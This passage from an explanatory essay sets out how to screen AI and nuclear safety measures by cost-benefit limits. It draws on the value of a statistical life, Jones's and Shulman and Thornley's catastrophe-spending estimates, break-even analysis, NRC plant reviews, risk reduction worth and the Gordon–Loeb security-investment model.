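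The economist Martin Weitzman made a more general version of this argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He began with the standard assumption that people value an extra dollar more when they are poorer. In a common form of the assumption, the value of an extra unit of consumption is

C^(−η)

where C is consumption and η (eta) is a positive number. As consumption approaches zero, this value rises without limit.

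Weitzman then took into account that economists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Allowing for uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely. Under his assumptions, as outcomes get worse, their probability falls too slowly to offset the rising value of an extra unit of consumption. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and so is the amount society should be willing to give up today to secure it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

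He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. The answer becomes finite if the analyst assumes a minimum level of consumption or some other limit on how bad a catastrophe could be. But he worried that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets that limit, which ordinary data cannot settle.

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions. The probability of extreme outcomes must fall slowly enough, and the value of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss can be finite. Nordhaus found the second condition implausible because it implies that society would pay an unlimited amount to remove even a tiny probability of losing all consumption, whereas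 people routinely accept small risks of disaster.

Nordhaus is right that an infinite expected loss follows from particular assumptions, not from the nature of catastrophes. But his reply doesn't remove the practical difficulty, because a finite estimate can still vary a hundredfold depending on where an analyst sets the cap.

For some AI risks, a cap is easy to defend. Fraud against a bank's customers cannot take more than the customers have or can borrow, and an outage at one company has a limited number of victims. Financial losses from any event cannot exceed the world's total wealth, though that cap is too high to rule out many measures. For mass death or human extinction, the cap also depends on the price analysts put on lives. If one defensible cap puts the limit below a measure's minimum cost and another puts it above, analysts should not reject the measure at this stage.

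## Harms that are hard to express in money

Analysts have to decide how much money is worth spending to prevent a death before they can use an upper limit on deaths to work out how much a safeguard may cost. Some other harms, such as a loss of privacy, have no agreed price. Analysts can still use the screen in these cases, but they should err on the high side when setting prices, just as they should when estimating probabilities.

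### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it (invented figures). Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = $1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million

The $10 million figure describes only how much money people will give up for a small reduction in their risk of death. It doesn't mean that anyone has agreed to die for that amount.

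Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing what they do. As examples of the second method, Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives spending on smoke alarms and the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

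A screen should use the top of that range. If a system's baseline is three expected deaths (also invented), the limit is $35.4 million at the main figure and $49.5 million at the highest, so a $40 million safeguard would fail at the main figure but pass at the highest. The nuclear method's price per person-rem converts radiation doses to money in the same way.

### Jones's estimate for AI

Charles Jones applied this price to human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone:

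1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

The sum of $100,000 per person is more than a year of US output per person (gross domestic product, or GDP), which is about $85,000. But it buys protection for the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, and people could pay it gradually. Jones suggests that 5–10% of income a year might be appropriate if the danger comes within 10 to 20 years. For 330 million Americans, the total is $33 trillion, which is the maximum averted harm if the analyst counts only American deaths.

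Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He accepts that the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

The $100,000 would be worth paying only for a measure that removed the whole risk. To estimate how much society should actually spend, Jones built a model in which people give up some consumption for a period, ten years in the main case, and then face a single chance of extinction. He assumes that spending can remove only half of the 1% risk, and that one full year's GDP would remove half of that half. If x is total spending, measured in years of GDP, then

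remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ˣ

Jones assumes that spending one year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and that spending a second year's GDP would reduce it to 0.625%. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so Jones varies these assumptions. The main case gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumption | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
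| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| A future generation the size of today's population also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

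These shares look too high on the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses up 1.58 years of GDP. It reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. GDP equals consumption in the model, and US consumption is about $56,000 per person a year, so the spending would cost about $88,000 per person, $55,000 more than the benefit.

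The cause seems to be a mix-up between years and decades. The formula counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the table's 15.8% would apply to an initial risk of 10%, and its 8.3% to a risk of 5%. At 1%, the best amount to spend in the main case would be zero, because even the first dollar would return only about 62 cents.

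The error doesn't affect the $100,000 limit, which doesn't depend on the model. The case for large spending at a 1% risk is weaker. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% probability justifies economically large action, which may be right, but only if spending works better than he assumes in his main case. Under those assumptions, a $10 billion research programme would lower the risk by only about 1 in 800,000. Spending could easily work better than that, and a good programme might do far better, at least while so little money goes into the problem.

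### From small risks to large ones

The $10 million price comes from people who gave up a small part of their income to avoid a small risk of death. At a 100% risk, the price is $10 million per person, which is about 118 years of US GDP per head and more than most people could pay.

Jones assumes that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. The same assumption gives a formula for the most a person would pay to remove a risk. Let p be the risk, V the value of a statistical life, and W the person's total consumption over the years in which they can spread the payment. Then

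most they would pay = pV / (1 + pV/W)

When p is tiny, this is almost exactly pV. As p grows, the payment can approach W but never reach it. With V at $10 million and consumption at $56,000 a year, the formula gives:

| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | Paid over 1 year | Paid over 10 years | Paid over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $982 | $998 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $36,000 | $85,000 | $96,000 |
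| 10% | $1 million | $53,000 | $359,000 | $691,000 |
| 100% | $10 million | $56,000 | $530,000 | $1.8 million |

Jones's $100,000 figure is still roughly right if people can pay over ten years or more. At a 10% risk, however, simple multiplication gives almost three times what they would pay over ten years. This overestimate is safe in a screen because it won't rule out a measure that should pass.

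Using the lower, wealth-limited figures instead would keep an expected loss finite even when it would otherwise be unbounded, but these figures measure what people would pay to remove a danger. The same people might demand far more to accept a danger that somebody else created. If a company has no right to expose its neighbours to a risk, the relevant amount is what the neighbours would demand to accept it, which is not limited by their wealth.

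Willingness to pay also depends on income. If analysts priced each country's deaths separately, a safeguard that protected poor people could fail the screen while an identical one for rich people passed. For a global harm, analysts can avoid this by using a single high price for every death, although that price would be higher than some local governments use.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and catastrophe

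Arguments for preventing human extinction often rely on the huge number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think governments can justify spending much more on prevention than they do, even without counting those people. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

The risk figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chances over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of a world population of up to 9 billion. An American's risk of dying in one within the decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

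Shulman and Thornley then list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and claim that together they would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit to Americans in three steps:

lives saved = 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500

value = 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

value today = $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The last step assumes that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discounts it at 7% a year. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. The $7 million price is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, so the programme passes even at deliberately unfavourable prices.

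The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a very large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the estimate without giving evidence for it. However, the programme would break even with a reduction of about 0.062 percentage points, a thirtieth of the total risk, so the estimate doesn't have to be exact.

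The result is little evidence about AI in particular, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Most of the rest pays for pandemic defences, including a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. A package can pass even if one part of it wastes money. On the same assumptions, the AI part would have to lower the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points to cover its own cost.

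Another objection concerns the price put on a life. Some American health researchers use a limit of $50,000 for each year of healthy life a treatment adds. Shulman and Thornley object that this figure is old and has no principled basis. At $100,000 a year, they calculate a benefit of $412 billion, which just covers the programme's cost. At $50,000 the benefit would be only $206 billion, so the programme would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worth its cost.

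Some global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, about 1/2,000 of the American price. This is a strong argument about where donors should give, but it doesn't show that the programme loses money. A government that rejected catastrophe prevention on these grounds would also have to abandon most of its spending on road safety.

Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI per century is equivalent to about 1.05% per decade. At Shulman and Thornley's lower set of prices, removing all of that risk would be worth about $6.8 trillion to Americans alone. Almost no real proposal costs that much, so a screen that used the total risk as its limit would reject almost nothing. If the risk were only 0.01% per decade (an invented figure), the limit would fall to about $65 billion, which is still more than most safeguards would cost.

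### Break-even analysis

When nobody can agree on the probability of a harm, analysts can ask how much a measure would have to reduce it. A measure repays its cost if

reduction in probability × harm ≥ cost

Dividing both sides by the harm gives the break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost / harm

A $10 billion programme against a $1 trillion harm must therefore cut the probability by

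$10 billion / $1 trillion = 1 percentage point

This rearranges the screen's inequality. If everyone agrees that the harm has at most a 0.5% chance of happening, no programme can cut that chance by a whole percentage point, so this one fails. The usual calculation gives the same answer, because the baseline is at most $5 billion and the programme costs $10 billion.

Break-even analysis is also a simple way to check Jones's main conclusion. In the published chapter, Jones still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Over ten years, that would cost $8,500 per person before discounting. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would have to lower each person's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points to break even, for example from 1% to 0.915%. A reader can judge whether that reduction is plausible without accepting the rest of the model.

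The analyst can also solve for the dollar value of a life instead of the probability. A hypothetical $50 million safeguard that could prevent at most two expected deaths and had no other benefits would break even only if a life were valued at $25 million or more. That is well above the Department of Transportation's range, so most people would reject the safeguard. Someone who values a life at $30 million can see that their disagreement with the others is about the value of a life.

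Governments already use this method when they can't quantify a benefit, and US guidance on regulation recommends it. People who study terrorism have a similar difficulty with rare attacks. A Cato Institute paper applies cost-benefit analysis and the cost per life saved to counterterrorism.

For AI, RAND published a report in October 2025 on what would have to be true for prevention, mitigation and response to be worth their costs. A second RAND study, from March 2026, uses break-even analysis to examine a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), the study tests whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. This is more useful than testing whether it pays under one favoured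 forecast.

The harm can come from many accidents rather than a single catastrophe. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI accidents may become a normal part of life, as accidents have in other complex systems. He cites scenarios that he and his RAND colleague David Frelinger based on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. If such accidents cost $500 million each on average (an invented figure), a $10 billion programme would break even by preventing 20 of them. That would be much easier to check afterwards than a small change in the probability of extinction.

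Very small break-even probabilities can be misleading. Against a $100 trillion harm, the $10 billion programme breaks even if it reduces the probability of the harm by only 0.01 percentage points. That figure would be the same whether the programme was useless or excellent, and decades without a catastrophe would not show which it was. Analysts should compare the required reduction with the largest one the measure could plausibly achieve. If nobody can estimate that, the measure passes the screen, but its small break-even probability is not a reason to fund it.

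### Screening without a single price

People can agree on every fact about a harm and still disagree about how bad it is. One person may care a great deal about privacy, while another thinks only deaths and injuries should count. The safe rule is to reject a measure only if it fails under every defensible set of values:

reject if minimum cost > the highest limit that any defensible set of values gives

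Suppose a system's baseline consists of 1.5 expected deaths, $5 million in property damage and 10,000 leaked medical records. (All figures in this example are invented except the prices of a life.)

| Harm | Low values | High values |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at $7 million or $16.5 million each | $10.5 million | $24.75 million |
| Property damage | $5 million | $5 million |
| Leaked records, at $50 or $500 each | $0.5 million | $5 million |
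| Limit | $16 million | $34.75 million |

A $40 million safeguard fails even with the high values, so the company can drop it without settling the argument. A $30 million safeguard fails with the low values but passes with the high ones, so it goes on to full analysis. If the company used the average of the two limits, about $25 million, it would reject the second safeguard too. The average may be a fair compromise in a final decision, but at this stage it would rule out a measure because of one side's values when the other side has good reason to want it.

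Adding up the highest price for each harm can make the limit higher than any one person would accept, for example if everyone who values privacy at $500 a record puts a low price on deaths. Calculating the total separately for each set of values and taking the highest would then be more accurate. Using the highest prices together is simpler, and its only drawback is that more measures pass.

The rule depends on which dollar values count as defensible. If one person insists that a leaked record is worth $1 billion and the analyst includes that view, no safeguard will fail the screen. A company that chooses the range after seeing what the safeguards cost can reject any it doesn't want. The company should therefore publish the range before it sees those costs, and the people exposed to the harm should have a say in it.

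Some people will refuse to name any price, for instance because they think a company has no right to risk strangers' lives for profit. Using a higher number would not satisfy them, since they object to making the trade at all. A limit on acceptable risk or a legal ban fits that view better than a screen.

Some moral concerns can be priced, though. Shulman and Thornley recommend counting what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, including concern for future generations. When the US Department of Justice assessed rules on access for disabled people, it counted what people who did not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who did. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges that could help survivors rebuild after a catastrophe.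 A screen that counted only deaths among living Americans could wrongly reject such a refuge, because the refuge might save very few of them.

### The British test of gross disproportion

British safety law is designed to favour the people at risk. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the courts interpret to mean that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A precaution that costs slightly more than its benefit is therefore still compulsory. The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a miner who died when an unsupported section of an underground road collapsed.

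In a screen, the test multiplies the limit:

reject if minimum cost > disproportion factor × maximum averted harm

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has not set a fixed factor. Its guidance cites those used at the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With the invented $40 million baseline, a factor of 2 raises the limit to $80 million and a factor of 10 to $400 million, so the $60 million safeguard that failed the ordinary screen would pass either way.

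The multiplier makes some sense when the people who bear the risk don't profit from it. It also allows for harms that the analysts missed or undervalued. But a company that spent $400 million to avert $40 million of harm might have prevented far more harm by spending the money elsewhere. If its analysts had already raised the baseline to allow for missing harms, the multiplier would adjust for them a second time. This double adjustment is harmless in a screen but can lead to overspending in a final decision.

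### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The United States has no fixed multiplier for nuclear safety, but its regulators may consider benefits they have not priced. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission call these benefits qualitative factors, and they decided the staff's 2012 recommendation on filtered vents.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan drew attention to a group of American reactors with similar, relatively small containments, the structures meant to keep radioactive material inside. In a severe accident, operators may have to release steam to keep the pressure from breaking the containment. A filter on the vent would catch much of the radioactive material carried by the steam.

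In November 2012, NRC staff gave the commissioners four options: keep the existing requirements for vents, require vents that would still work in a severe accident, require filters as well, or set a performance standard and let each plant decide how to meet it. The staff recommended filters, even though they had found that the quantified benefits alone did not cover the costs of the proposed changes.

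The staff based the recommendation on other considerations. The most important was defence in depth, the principle of having several independent barriers so that safety does not depend on any one of them. They also cited uncertainty about how severe accidents develop, the possibility that one event could damage several reactors, better control of hydrogen, and the use of filters in other countries.

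These considerations differ in kind. The calculation had not fully captured the harm of an accident at several reactors, so the best remedy is to add that harm to the baseline. Defence in depth is partly a precaution against mistakes in the calculation, which is a good reason to use a higher limit. Foreign practice may be evidence that other regulators have noticed something missing from the American analysis, but it is not itself a harm or a benefit.

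In March 2013 the commissioners required vents that would work in a severe accident but did not order filters. They told the staff to study filtering strategies as part of a possible new rule and to ask for detailed guidance on using qualitative factors. In August 2015 they ended work on the rule without requiring filters.

A list of unpriced benefits could justify almost any measure. Break-even analysis limits this by calculating how much those benefits would need to be worth. Suppose a filter costs $15 million and its quantified benefits are worth at most $5 million (invented figures). The unpriced benefits must then be worth at least $10 million to justify the filter. An AI company could apply the same test to a safeguard whose quantified benefits are worth less than it costs, and reject it only if nobody can make a reasonable case that the unpriced benefits would make up the difference.

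## Narrower limits for individual measures

Comparing every measure with the whole baseline is safe but weak. Most measures act on only part of the risk, so many of them pass even though they could never repay their cost. Analysts can reject more of these by supposing that a measure works perfectly, but only where it can act. This gives the pathway limit:

pathway limit = baseline − expected harm with the measure's pathways removed

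Suppose the $40 million baseline consists of $25 million from cyberattacks, $12 million from fraud and $3 million from everything else (invented figures, like all the AI examples below). A fraud filter that costs $20 million passes when compared with the whole baseline, but fails against its pathway limit because it could avert at most $12 million.

The limit has to include every pathway the measure might affect. Identity checks on new customers may be meant to stop fraud, but they could also deter people planning cyberattacks. The limit for identity checks therefore covers both harms and comes to $37 million. An analyst who counted only fraud could wrongly reject the checks.

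*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes estimates that a developer could use for this purpose, comparing the risk without the AI assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one. The difference between the first two is the assistant's marginal risk, which is the most that perfect safeguards on the assistant could avert.

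The example covers only one pathway, in which the assistant helps novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It therefore needs a separate argument that the assistant could not cause the same kind of harm in any other way. Without that argument, a limit based on novices could be far too low, because it would leave out well-funded criminal groups.

### Perfect batteries at a nuclear plant

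The NRC's *NUREG-1437, Supplement 3* (2001) reviews a screen of this kind at Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1. Entergy, the plant's operator, started with 169 candidate improvements. According to the NRC staff's September 2000 draft, Entergy dropped 81 because they did not apply to the plant or were already in place, and another 38 because they would cost more than the maximum benefit, which it had doubled to allow for external events.

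For the remaining 50, Entergy assumed that each improvement would eliminate every accident sequence it was meant to address. Many candidates addressed the same problem, so 19 calculations covered all 50. Four of those calculations show how severe the test was:

| What Entergy assumed | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries work perfectly for 24 hours | Four, including extra capacity and fuel cells | All rejected |
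| The plant never loses off-site power | Nine, including gas turbine generators and underground power lines | All rejected |
| No steam generator tube ever ruptures | Seven, including new steam generators | All rejected |
| Operators never fail to switch to recirculated cooling water | Two: more emphasis in training, and an automatic switch | Training passed, automatic switch rejected |

Screening by maximum benefit had removed 38 of the 88 candidate measures applicable to the plant. Pathway limits removed 49 of the remaining 50, leaving only the training, which had the same limit as the automatic switch but presumably cost much less.

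The battery improvements failed the screening because there was little risk left for them to reduce. Station blackout, the loss of both off-site power and the main backup generators, had once been the plant's largest source of core-damage risk, but by the time of the review it accounted for less than 1%. Entergy had added an independent diesel generator and a fourth battery charger, and a new analysis had raised the estimated battery life from two hours to five. The same battery improvements might have passed a few years earlier.

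Part of that fall in risk came from better modelling rather than changes to the plant, which shows a weakness of pathway limits. Suppose blackouts account for 0.5% of the estimated risk, but the true risk from blackouts is ten times higher. Correcting the mistake would raise the estimated total risk by only 4.5% but the limit for a measure against blackouts tenfold. Analysts therefore need a wider margin for error on each pathway than on the total.

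An NRC glossary distinguishes conservative analysis from bounding analysis. In a conservative analysis, analysts might set the probability of an operator's error at a level the true probability is unlikely to exceed. In a bounding analysis, they assume that the operator always makes the error. To find an upper limit on a safeguard's benefit, analysts do the reverse and assume that the failure it addresses never happens.

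Entergy did not always go that far. To evaluate a third pump for one of the cooling systems, it added the pump to the risk model, so the result presumably depended on how reliable the model assumed the pump to be. Rejecting the pump was probably still right, because in another calculation Entergy assumed that the plant never lost that cooling system, and even extra training was not worth its cost. A pump would cost more than training and could hardly avert more harm than never losing the system.

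Analysts can also lower the limit by leaving out the allowance for external events when a measure cannot affect them. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the example of guard pipes around a main steam line, which help only with accidents that begin inside the plant's own systems. In its sample calculation, half of the $880,922 maximum benefit comes from external events, so the limit for guard pipes is $440,461.

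### Risk reduction worth

Running the risk model again for each measure takes time. Nuclear analysts often have a shortcut, because their models already produce a figure called risk reduction worth (RRW) for each piece of equipment and operator action. W. E. Vesely and colleagues at Battelle Columbus Laboratories defined it in a 1983 report for the NRC. It is the present risk divided by the risk that would remain if the item never failed:

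RRW = baseline / remaining harm with a perfect item

An item that makes no difference has an RRW of 1. Rearranging the definition gives

remaining harm = baseline / RRW

limit = baseline − baseline / RRW = baseline × (1 − 1/RRW)

The Nuclear Energy Institute suggests 1.005 as a possible cut-off for the failures that matter most. For the $880,922 baseline, an item at the cut-off has a limit of

$880,922 × (1 − 1/1.005) = about $4,400

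Even a procedure change usually costs several tens of thousands of dollars, so an analyst can drop every measure that affects only items below the cut-off. The table applies the same formula to the Institute's sample values, which may describe a different plant from the one in the worked example.

| Failure removed | RRW | Share of risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure coolant injection fails | 1.497 | 33.2% | $292,000 |
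| A faulty interlock blocks low-pressure injection | 1.347 | 25.8% | $227,000 |
| Relief valves fail to open | 1.272 | 21.4% | $189,000 |
| The plant loses its feedwater | 1.179 | 15.2% | $134,000 |
| Operators fail to open the relief valves | 1.111 | 10.0% | $88,000 |

If all five values refer to core damage, the shares add up to about 106%. The total can exceed 100% because one accident can require several failures, and preventing any one of them prevents the accident, so the same harm counts towards several limits. Each limit is valid for a single measure, but their sum would overestimate what the five improvements could achieve together.

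The limit depends heavily on the choice of risk measure. At Arkansas Nuclear One, accidents in which radioactive material bypassed the containment accounted for 0.4% of core-damage frequency but 35% of the expected radiation dose to the public, according to the NRC draft. An improvement that eliminated them would have an RRW of about 1.004 for core damage and 1.54 for dose. An analyst who looked only at core damage would set the limit on averted dose almost 90 times too low.

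The Nuclear Energy Institute addresses this in its later guide for plants seeking a second renewal by telling analysts to check the RRW for core damage and for every category of radioactive release. If none is above 1.05, the measure can provide at most about 5% of the maximum benefit. Analysts of AI safety measures would need a similar check, since a pathway that causes 1% of incidents could cause most of the harm.

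The same guide warns that a measure may affect several failures at once. If a plant has two backup pumps and either can prevent an accident, making one perfect removes the risk, so making the other perfect as well adds nothing. When the failures cause separate accidents, their shares of the risk add up. The reliable method is to set all the affected failures to zero together and run the model again.

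RRW also misses measures that make an accident less harmful without making it less likely. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the example of an outdoor spray system that would wash radioactive material out of the air escaping from a damaged containment. The system wouldn't make any failure rarer, so it would appear worthless under an RRW based on frequency. A plan for quickly warning the victims of a data leak would appear worthless for the same reason.

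Two other importance measures are more common, according to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of risk from accidents that involve a particular failure, and for a single failure it normally equals 1 − 1/RRW. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk would rise if the item were certain to fail.

Risk achievement worth can't be used to set an upper limit on the benefit of improving a measure. Suppose an access control on an AI model's weights, the numbers that define the model, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and its failure would multiply the expected harm by 100. Removing the control would be reckless, but it already works so well that making it perfect would avert only about 0.1% of the baseline expected harm.

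Analysts should also check which risk is the numerator. A footnote in the Nuclear Energy Institute guide defines RRW as the reduced risk divided by the present risk, which would make every value 1 or less. The guide's example of 1.05 is possible only under the usual definition, which divides the present risk by the reduced risk.

### When attackers switch routes

Ordinary pathway limits are unsafe for many AI risks because an attacker who finds one route closed can try another, whereas a pump does not fail more often because the batteries have improved.

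Suppose two routes lead to the same $100 million harm, and attackers are certain to succeed if either is open.

| Routes closed | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | $100 million |
| A only | $100 million |
| B only | $100 million |
| Both | $0 |

Closing either route alone averts nothing, as with the three developers whose safeguards worked only together, so each route has an RRW of 1 and a pathway limit of zero. If closing each route costs $10 million, an analyst who scores the two measures separately will reject both. Closing both would cost $20 million and avert $100 million in harm, a net gain of $80 million.

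The earlier proof that a package cannot make a rejected measure worthwhile does not apply here, because it covers only comparisons with the whole baseline. Estimating each measure's limit with the other routes already closed fixes the problem. Closing either A or B averts $100 million once the other is closed, so both measures pass and the full analysis can consider them as a pair.

The general version of this limit is the most that a measure could reduce expected harm, whatever other measures are already in place. If a measure's minimum cost exceeds this limit, any package that includes the measure would be better without it, because removing it saves the company more than the limit and raises expected harm by no more than the limit. As before, this assumes that the minimum cost is the lowest the measure could have in any realistic package.

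Partial switching causes a less obvious error. Suppose routes A and B each carry $50 million of expected harm, and 80% of attackers switch to the other route if theirs is closed. Closing A alone averts only $10 million, because $40 million of harm moves to B. Closing B afterwards averts the remaining $90 million.

Because of switching, a measure can avert more than its route's present share of the harm, so that share is not a safe upper limit. An analyst who ignored switching would set the limit for each measure at its route's present share, $50 million, and reject a measure on route A that costs $60 million. But if route B were already closed, that measure would avert $90 million, for a net gain of $30 million.

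Safeguards can also depend on each other along a single route. In the model from Clymer and colleagues, safeguards deter people partly by making misuse take longer. Suppose every attacker gives up if evading the safeguards takes more than five weeks. A filter that takes three weeks to evade would deter nobody alone, and neither would account bans that add three weeks. Using both would deter everyone, because evading them would take six weeks.

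Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, but the developer never has to judge whether bans would work alone. In the main test, people trying to evade the safeguards keep their accounts. Whenever the system would have banned them, the testers add the time it would have taken to get a new account, which a separate team works out. The developer estimates the remaining harm only after combining the results.

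A measure's limit is sometimes highest when some other routes are still open. If an attack needs both stolen passwords and an unpatched server, fixing either prevents it, so a perfect password system is worth most while the server is unpatched. Analysts should therefore calculate the limit with none of the other measures in place and again with all of them. When some measures support each other and others overlap, a combination in between may give an even higher limit. With ten measures, there are 512 combinations of the other nine. If checking them all is impractical, analysts can use the whole baseline harm, which is always a safe limit.

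The repaired limit passes more measures, including some that are useless in practice. For example, closing routes A and B would avert nothing if attackers had a third route that nobody could close. Comparing the total cost of a set of measures with the harm they could avert together will rule out some of these. If there were 12 routes and closing each cost $10 million, closing all of them would cost $120 million to avert $100 million of harm. Closing only some would avert nothing, so the company could reject the whole set.

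### The Gordon–Loeb model

A well-known rule in the economics of computer security seems to offer a much tighter limit, capping what a company should spend on protection at about 37% of its expected loss. The rule comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland.

In their model, v is the probability of a breach without further spending, and L is the loss from a breach after allowing for how likely an attack is. The expected loss is therefore vL. If the company spends z, the breach probability falls to S(z, v), and the company chooses z to maximise

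[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the breach probability by less than the one before. They study two breach functions:

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

Here α (alpha) and β (beta) describe how well spending works, with α above zero and β at least 1.

An expected loss of $40 million, with β = 1 and α = 0.1 per million dollars spent, illustrates how the first function behaves.

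| Spending | Remaining expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $26.7 million | $8.3 million |
| $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $20 million | $13.3 million | $6.7 million |
| $30 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $40 million | $8 million | −$8 million |

The best amount is $10 million, or 25% of the expected loss, and with β = 1 no value of α gives a higher share. The largest possible share rises with β towards 1/e, which is about 36.8%. (The number e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms.)

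The second function has the same ceiling but a stranger pattern. With L = $100 million and the same α, the best amount to spend is:

| Initial breach probability | Expected loss | Best spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | $0 |
| 5% | $5 million | $1.3 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $17.9 million |
| 95% | $95 million | $0 |

At 95% the company has the most to lose, but under this function a very vulnerable system is so hard to protect that the first dollar spent averts less than a dollar of loss. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a company may do better to protect its moderately vulnerable systems than its most vulnerable ones. That conclusion follows from the formula they chose, so it would be a poor reason to give up on a badly protected AI system without checking how much a safeguard could help.

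#### Where the 37% comes from

In 2012 Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge separately showed that the rule holds for a much wider class of functions, the log-convex ones. With these, each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it.

The argument is short. Let x be the fraction of the original risk that remains at the best level of spending, z*. At that point the last dollar averts exactly one dollar of loss. The remaining loss is x × vL, so the last dollar removes a fraction 1/(x × vL) of it. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so

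ln(1/x) ≥ z* / (x × vL)

z* ≤ vL × x × ln(1/x)

The largest possible value of x × ln(1/x) is 1/e, reached at x = 1/e, so the best level of spending is at most vL/e.

In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the original model to include the losses that a breach imposes on other people. Counting those losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of their expected value. For the firm whose own expected loss was $100 million while society's was $10 billion, the best level of spending under this rule would be at most about $37 million from shareholders' point of view and $3.7 billion from society's.

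#### Where it fails

Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the 37% ceiling does not follow from Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions. He constructed a breach function that meets those assumptions but makes it optimal to spend up to 50% of the expected loss. He could raise the share close to 100% by relaxing the assumptions slightly.

For example, if every dollar averts $1.01 of loss until none is left, the company should spend $39.6 million, or 99% of the expected loss, to remove the whole $40 million risk. Each dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the one before, so the function isn't log-convex.

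Also in 2006, Kjell Hausken studied functions in which early spending achieves little and later spending achieves more. Some AI safeguards probably work like this. A monitoring system that covers half of a company's servers may be almost useless if attackers can find the other half.

Even where the 37% rule holds, it only sets an upper limit on the best amount to spend when the company can choose any amount. Unlike the screen, it doesn't identify spending that would lose money. In the first example, 37% of the expected loss is $14.7 million, but every amount below $30 million produces a net gain.

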